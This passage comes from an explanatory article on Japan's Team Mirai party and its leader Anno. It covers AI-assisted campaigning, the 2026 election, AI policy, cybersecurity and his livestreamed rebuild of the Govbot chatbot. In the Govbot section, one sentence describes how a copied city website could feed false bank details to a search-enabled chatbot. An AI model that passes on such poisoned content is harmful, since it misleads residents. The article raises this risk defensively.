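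Others object that the bot runs on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. They fear that information could leak abroad or that foreigners could influence Japanese policy, and some call this "digital colonialism". The danger is small when a chatbot explains a public manifesto, but greater when a foreign model interviews citizens or summarizes their views, because its questions and summaries then affect what Japanese politicians hear.

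The party has also begun to make its own management more transparent. It published its internal targets for October to December 2026, and by 30 October its departments had rated 4 of their 77 targets as achieved and 44 as on track, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026). The party sets these targets and rates its own progress, but supporters can now see the 29 that were neither achieved nor on track.

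### Who votes for Team Mirai and why

As in Tokyo, few of the party's voters can have used its software to discuss policy, since the 38,000 questions asked before the February election equal only 1% of the party's votes. Many more people saw its videos. During the 2025 campaign, its official YouTube channel had 7.9 million views, and its short Instagram videos had 5.2 million views in 30 days. Before the 2026 vote, Action Board recorded about 100,000 actions per day, and many of the actions it rewards are ordinary campaigning.

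The main issue of the 2026 campaign was the consumption tax, a sales tax of 10% on most goods and 8% on food. Most parties promised to cut it because prices were rising. Team Mirai was the only party to reject a cut outright, according to Chai and Crabtree. It proposed lower social insurance premiums and an income tax reduction that grows with the number of children in a family. Its platform also called for investment in AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles. Anno argues that the consumption tax pays for social security, that a cut would give the most to people who spend the most, and that politicians would find it very hard to raise the rate again.

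Chai and Crabtree think this won the party many votes, because supporters of a cut had several parties to choose from while opponents converged on Team Mirai. A commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics*, also credits the party's lone stand, along with its constructive tone. A quarter of Japanese people opposed a cut, according to Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Japanese Oppose Consumption Tax Cut* (2026), so the party had plenty of voters to win over. Chai and Crabtree also cite a survey in which most economists doubted that removing the tax on food would help the economy.

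But it is too strong to say that opponents of a tax cut "converged" on Team Mirai, which won 6.7% of the vote. Even if all its voters opposed a cut, and opposition was as common among voters as in Jiji's poll, nearly three-quarters of the opponents who voted chose another party. Jiji found that 26% of LDP supporters opposed any cut, as did 30% of Democratic Party for the People supporters, even though the latter party had campaigned for one. Team Mirai's supporters were among the most likely to back their own party's tax pledge. That may be because the pledge attracted them, but people also tend to adopt the views of a party they already like.

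The party did especially well among voters with no regular party. Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026) reports an exit poll in which the party took 11.4% of their proportional votes, against 25.0% for the LDP. Brookings' *Japan's thunderbolt election* treats the gains of Team Mirai and the right-wing party Sanseito as a sign of continuing frustration among some voters. Anno similarly told HuffPost Korea that the result reflected how many people wanted to believe politics could change more than it reflected his party's ability. Schneier on Security associates the party with young, urban voters, though Anno rejects the idea that it serves only the young.

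The software could also have won votes indirectly if it had led the party to its position on the tax. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the party reviewed dozens of public suggestions before deciding to keep the rate where it was. They write that the party "maintained" a contrarian position after the feedback, which suggests that the consultation tested a view its leaders already held.

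## Anno's positions on AI policy and his work in the Diet

Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, before Anno won his seat there that July. Under the Act, the government must set up an AI strategy headquarters, write an AI Basic Plan, issue guidelines and investigate how people develop and use AI. The Act has no penalties. When AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance or advice, as Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told his AI advisers on 2 June.

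One of the advisers thought the lack of penalties could be an advantage, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of that meeting (内閣府, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). The adviser argued that authorities with the power to punish often hesitate to use it in unclear cases, while officials with milder powers can start asking questions sooner. This works as long as companies listen. A company that depends on Japanese customers probably will, but a foreign developer with few of them could ignore the advice.

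The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of "Japan's AI Basic Plan"* groups the plan's policies under four aims: using AI, developing it, making it more trustworthy, and adapting work and institutions to it. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now. It pays much more attention to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, in its July 2026 draft of the second plan.

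### Growth

In its 2025 industry policy, Team Mirai calls AI the key to Japan's future growth. It cites a 2024 survey in which fewer than 20% of companies used generative AI at work. The party would give small businesses tax relief when they invest in AI, create special zones for technologies such as self-driving cars, build more data centres and support Japanese language models.

Low use of AI also means that Japan has a lot to gain from catching up. Yutaka Matsuo, in whose laboratory Anno studied, made this argument in June 2025 as chair of the government's AI advisers. He later spoke to the ruling LDP's committee that wrote *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), the party's white paper on AI. In it, the LDP sets a national goal of becoming an "AI-driven state", which would redesign industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI is available. The party reasons that an ageing country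 with too few workers gains more than most from automation.

The two parties therefore agree on the general direction. The LDP goes further into defence and is more explicit that Japan should not try to make everything itself. It would have Japan concentrate on products that other countries' AI industries need, such as silicon wafers and chipmaking machines.

Anno's forecasts are bolder than his party's industry policy. According to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*, he said in a July 2026 television interview that AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution because "thinking intelligence" had become cheap. The following month, he told HuffPost Korea that stagnant productivity was at the root of Japan's price problem, and that his party's proposed investment in new industries would help by increasing supply.

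His party's budget depends partly on such growth. Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto proposes to borrow first and find permanent funding over about ten years from growth and changes to taxes and spending. The example policies it lists would cost about 11.8 trillion yen a year. Only 0.5 trillion of this is for data centres and reskilling, while 7 trillion is for lower social insurance premiums.

The government expects faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. After ten years, that would add about 2%, or roughly 12 trillion yen, to an economy of 600 trillion yen. If the state collected a third of the extra output, it would gain 4 trillion yen a year, about a third of what the party's examples cost. The party would have to find the rest through its tax and spending reforms. But if Anno is right to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, the government's estimate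 is far too low and his party's plan looks much more affordable.

The manifesto also describes two possible futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In one, AGI ends the labour shortage and tax revenue soars, but most of the gains go to a small group, so the party would consider a broad safety net such as a basic income. In the other, office workers who fear for their jobs stop spending, which sets off a financial crisis.

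### Jobs

Anno raised unemployment caused by AI in the upper house's special committee on digital matters on 8 July 2026. J-CAST ニュース's *「AI失業」近未来の日本でも増える恐れに警鐘 チームみらい安野氏が国会で繰り返した「謎」のキーワード* (2026) gives his question in full. He cited a 2025 Stanford University study of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, which found that employment in these jobs among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16% relative to other occupations in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. He added that many computing students in Japan feared *gyurareru*, a slang verb for losing your job or role to AI. The word comes from "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

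Anno asked the labour ministry which statistics it used to track AI's effect on jobs, how detailed they were and what period they covered. If they were not good enough, he wanted the ministry to continuously monitor the occupations most exposed to AI. The ministry answered that there had been no large effect so far, including on young people.

That could be true of employment as a whole without addressing the students' worry. Suppose a country has a million software developers, of whom 80,000 are aged 22 to 25. If 16% of the young developers' jobs disappear, the occupation loses 12,800 jobs, or 1.3%. A small rise in hiring of older developers would hide this loss, so the ministry needs figures for each age group within each occupation.

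The ministry's answer also fits poorly with the LDP's April white paper, which listed AI's growing effect on the labour market, including on young people, among Japan's current problems and recommended regular surveys with published results. The government's July draft plan also includes research into which jobs AI replaces and which it assists. Anno was therefore asking for something the ruling party already wanted, which makes it more likely to happen but harder to credit to him if it does.

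He told the committee that good data would let the government respond in time with reskilling and help for people changing jobs. His party aims to support a million people a year in learning AI-related skills. Its 200 billion yen for reskilling would provide at most 200,000 yen per person, which could pay for a course but not for several months without a salary.

Anno cites Japan's shortage of drivers as a reason to support self-driving vehicles, and he wants to automate buses too. The shortage therefore offers little reassurance to computing graduates worried about finding work.

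### Cyberattacks

On 6 October 2026 Anno warned on X that AI models with strong hacking abilities were spreading. Citing a series of data leaks, he said Japan needed to respond quickly, according to ITmedia AI＋'s *チームみらい安野氏「サイバー攻撃能力の高いAIモデルが拡散」 相次ぐ情報漏えい受け「対応を急ぐ必要がある」* (2026). In April he had told the Diet that models matching the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could become widespread within months. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.3, in August. Anno wrote that it seemed almost as capable as Mythos and that his prediction had come true.

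Four months is within his forecast, although his view of GLM-5.3 is an impression, not a test result. The model's openness matters because once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or see what they do with it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can close an attacker's account.

Anno had already argued in the HuffPost Korea interview that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier and lets people automate disinformation. He wants Japan to give these less visible threats an appropriate share of its defence resources, because security debates tend to focus on equipment and troops.

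The government's July draft is more specific. Officials would warn operators of essential infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance, and use powerful AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own important systems. The AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI models, would assess how well they can hack. Anno agrees with the government about the danger and mainly complains about speed. Speed matters because an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. A large bank may fix a flaw in a day, while a small town with one computer specialist could take weeks.

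Anno's own party, Team Mirai, has to take the same precautions. Because it publishes its code, volunteers can find and report flaws, but attackers can now use AI to look for them too. A leak from the party's consultation site would do much more damage once the party connects the site to Japan's digital identity system, as Anno plans.

### Regulation and advanced AI

Anno's cybersecurity warnings concern what people might do with powerful models. News coverage does not show his views on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), the danger of people losing control of advanced AI, or a treaty to restrict it. He may have discussed these subjects in the Diet or elsewhere. The lack of reported statements is not evidence that he considers the risks small or would oppose stricter rules.

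His party has said a little about international rules. Its AGI crisis scenario includes international cooperation on AI and control of the technology among the possible responses. The party also wants government, companies and universities to work together on international rules for AI safety. This is part of its industry policy, whose stated purpose is to make Japanese industry more competitive, since Europe, the United States and China often set the standards that Japanese companies must follow.

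The two purposes can coincide. A strict safety test for self-driving cars would protect pedestrians and could also favour Japanese carmakers that already pass it. But the two purposes conflict when the safest rule would keep a Japanese product off the market, and the party does not say which should come first in that case.

The LDP's proposals are more specific, although it wrote them a year later. The party argues in its white paper that Japan can no longer wait for a serious accident before legislating. The LDP would strengthen enforcement of Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers government investigations, and expand the AI Safety Institute. It also wants Japan to host an AI summit in fiscal 2028 and to prepare the Hiroshima AI Process, a Japanese-led international framework for AI governance, for the arrival of AGI.

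### Rebuilding Govbot

Anno made his best-known argument about government software in a livestream in late November 2026. The government had launched Govbot in March 2024 to answer residents' questions about national and local services. A user chooses from 17 categories or types a question, and the software searches for a match in a list of answers prepared by ministries. Anno strongly supports the idea of such a service but says Govbot makes little use of AI and gives a lot of wrong information.

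Anno gave spoken instructions to an AI system, which built a replacement for Govbot while viewers watched. The new chatbot quickly explained how to get a passport, but its answer did not account for a recent change in the fee. Anno had the AI add web search, and the chatbot then gave the correct fee. He finished after about an hour and 15 minutes. テレ朝NEWS's *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (2026) reports that the government had spent 540 million yen developing and running Govbot over more than two years. The ministry in charge told the broadcaster that it was too busy to comment.

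Anno compares the time he took to build a first version with the cost of building a public service and keeping it open. The passport fee is a good example of the work between those two stages, because someone has to know the right answer to notice a wrong one. A service like Govbot also covers many procedures that can differ from one town to the next. If 1,000 people each asked a chatbot one question a day and it answered 98% correctly, about 20 of them would leave with wrong information. Govbot makes mistakes too. Officials could put the same few hundred questions to both systems and count the errors, which would be much fairer than comparing prices.

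Web search corrected the fee, but it also creates a security problem. An attacker could copy a city's website and change the bank details, which the chatbot might then pass on. The developers would have to limit the search to official pages and protect what residents type, since people who ask about benefits may mention an illness or a debt.

Anno said his version would free officials from updating the list of answers. They would still have to keep the official web pages correct, and somebody would have to pay for the AI model and repair the chatbot when a website or the model changed. These costs could easily be much lower than Govbot's, but nobody can measure them from a livestream.

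Liability is harder to settle. A ministry can check a prepared answer before anyone sees it, but nobody has read a chatbot's new answer before the user does. If a parent misses the deadline for a benefit because the chatbot gave the wrong date, the parent will want to know who is responsible, as readers of *Circuit Switcher* might after a crash. The government's draft plan leaves responsibility for harm caused by AI for continued study.

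The demonstration supports a proposal in Team Mirai's manifesto, though it does not prove that Govbot was worth 540 million yen. The party wants a team of about ten engineers to build and test prototypes while a digital policy is still being planned. It complains that government projects move from requirements to design, development and testing without being able to return to an earlier stage, so even small corrections become expensive. With a prototype that takes an hour to build, officials could find out before signing a contract that people dislike choosing from 17 categories.

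### Changing how the Diet works

Anno also wants to modernise parliament. He and Masaaki Taira of the LDP lead a cross-party study group on AI and democracy. They launched it in October 2025, and by July 2026 it had 18 members from seven parties. The founders wanted to discuss disinformation, election interference through social media and people who flood public consultations with comments. They also planned to propose reforms of the Diet by the end of 2025, but the group did not complete its proposals until 7 July 2026.

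The proposals deal mostly with the Diet's daily work, which still relies heavily on paper, telephones and fax machines. The group wants parliamentary staff to use AI to summarise documents, check the wording of bills and draft likely questions and answers. A person would make the final check, and staff would keep records of how they used the software. Whoever checks a summary should look for missing minority views, as with summaries of public comments.

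The group also proposes:

- sending documents electronically by default, with paper for those who ask for it;
- allowing computers and tablets, with internet access, in the main chambers;
- letting members take part remotely in limited cases such as childbirth, illness or caring for a relative;
- installing screens in the chambers and committee rooms;
- accepting electronic petitions, which people would sign with Japan's digital identity system.

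The parties could allow tablets by simple agreement, but electronic petitions would require a new law. Remote attendance raises a constitutional question, because the constitution requires members to be "present". In 2022 the lower house's constitutional commission concluded that this could include online attendance in an emergency, but being at home with a newborn is not that kind of emergency. The group therefore asks only for further discussion of remote attendance and voting.

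Anno submitted the proposals to the presiding officers of both houses on 24 July. On 29 October the broadcaster NHK reported that the LDP had drafted a proposal to allow tablets in the main chamber, and Anno reacted on X with "うおおおおお", roughly "Woooooah", according to J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026). Three LDP politicians belonged to the study group and may have helped persuade their party. In 2019, 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries already allowed such devices in both full sessions and committees.

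The LDP's draft is also narrower than the group's request because it would restrict the tablets' communication functions. If the Diet blocked internet access altogether, members could read a bill on their tablets but could not check a minister's figures or ask an AI system to explain a clause during the debate.
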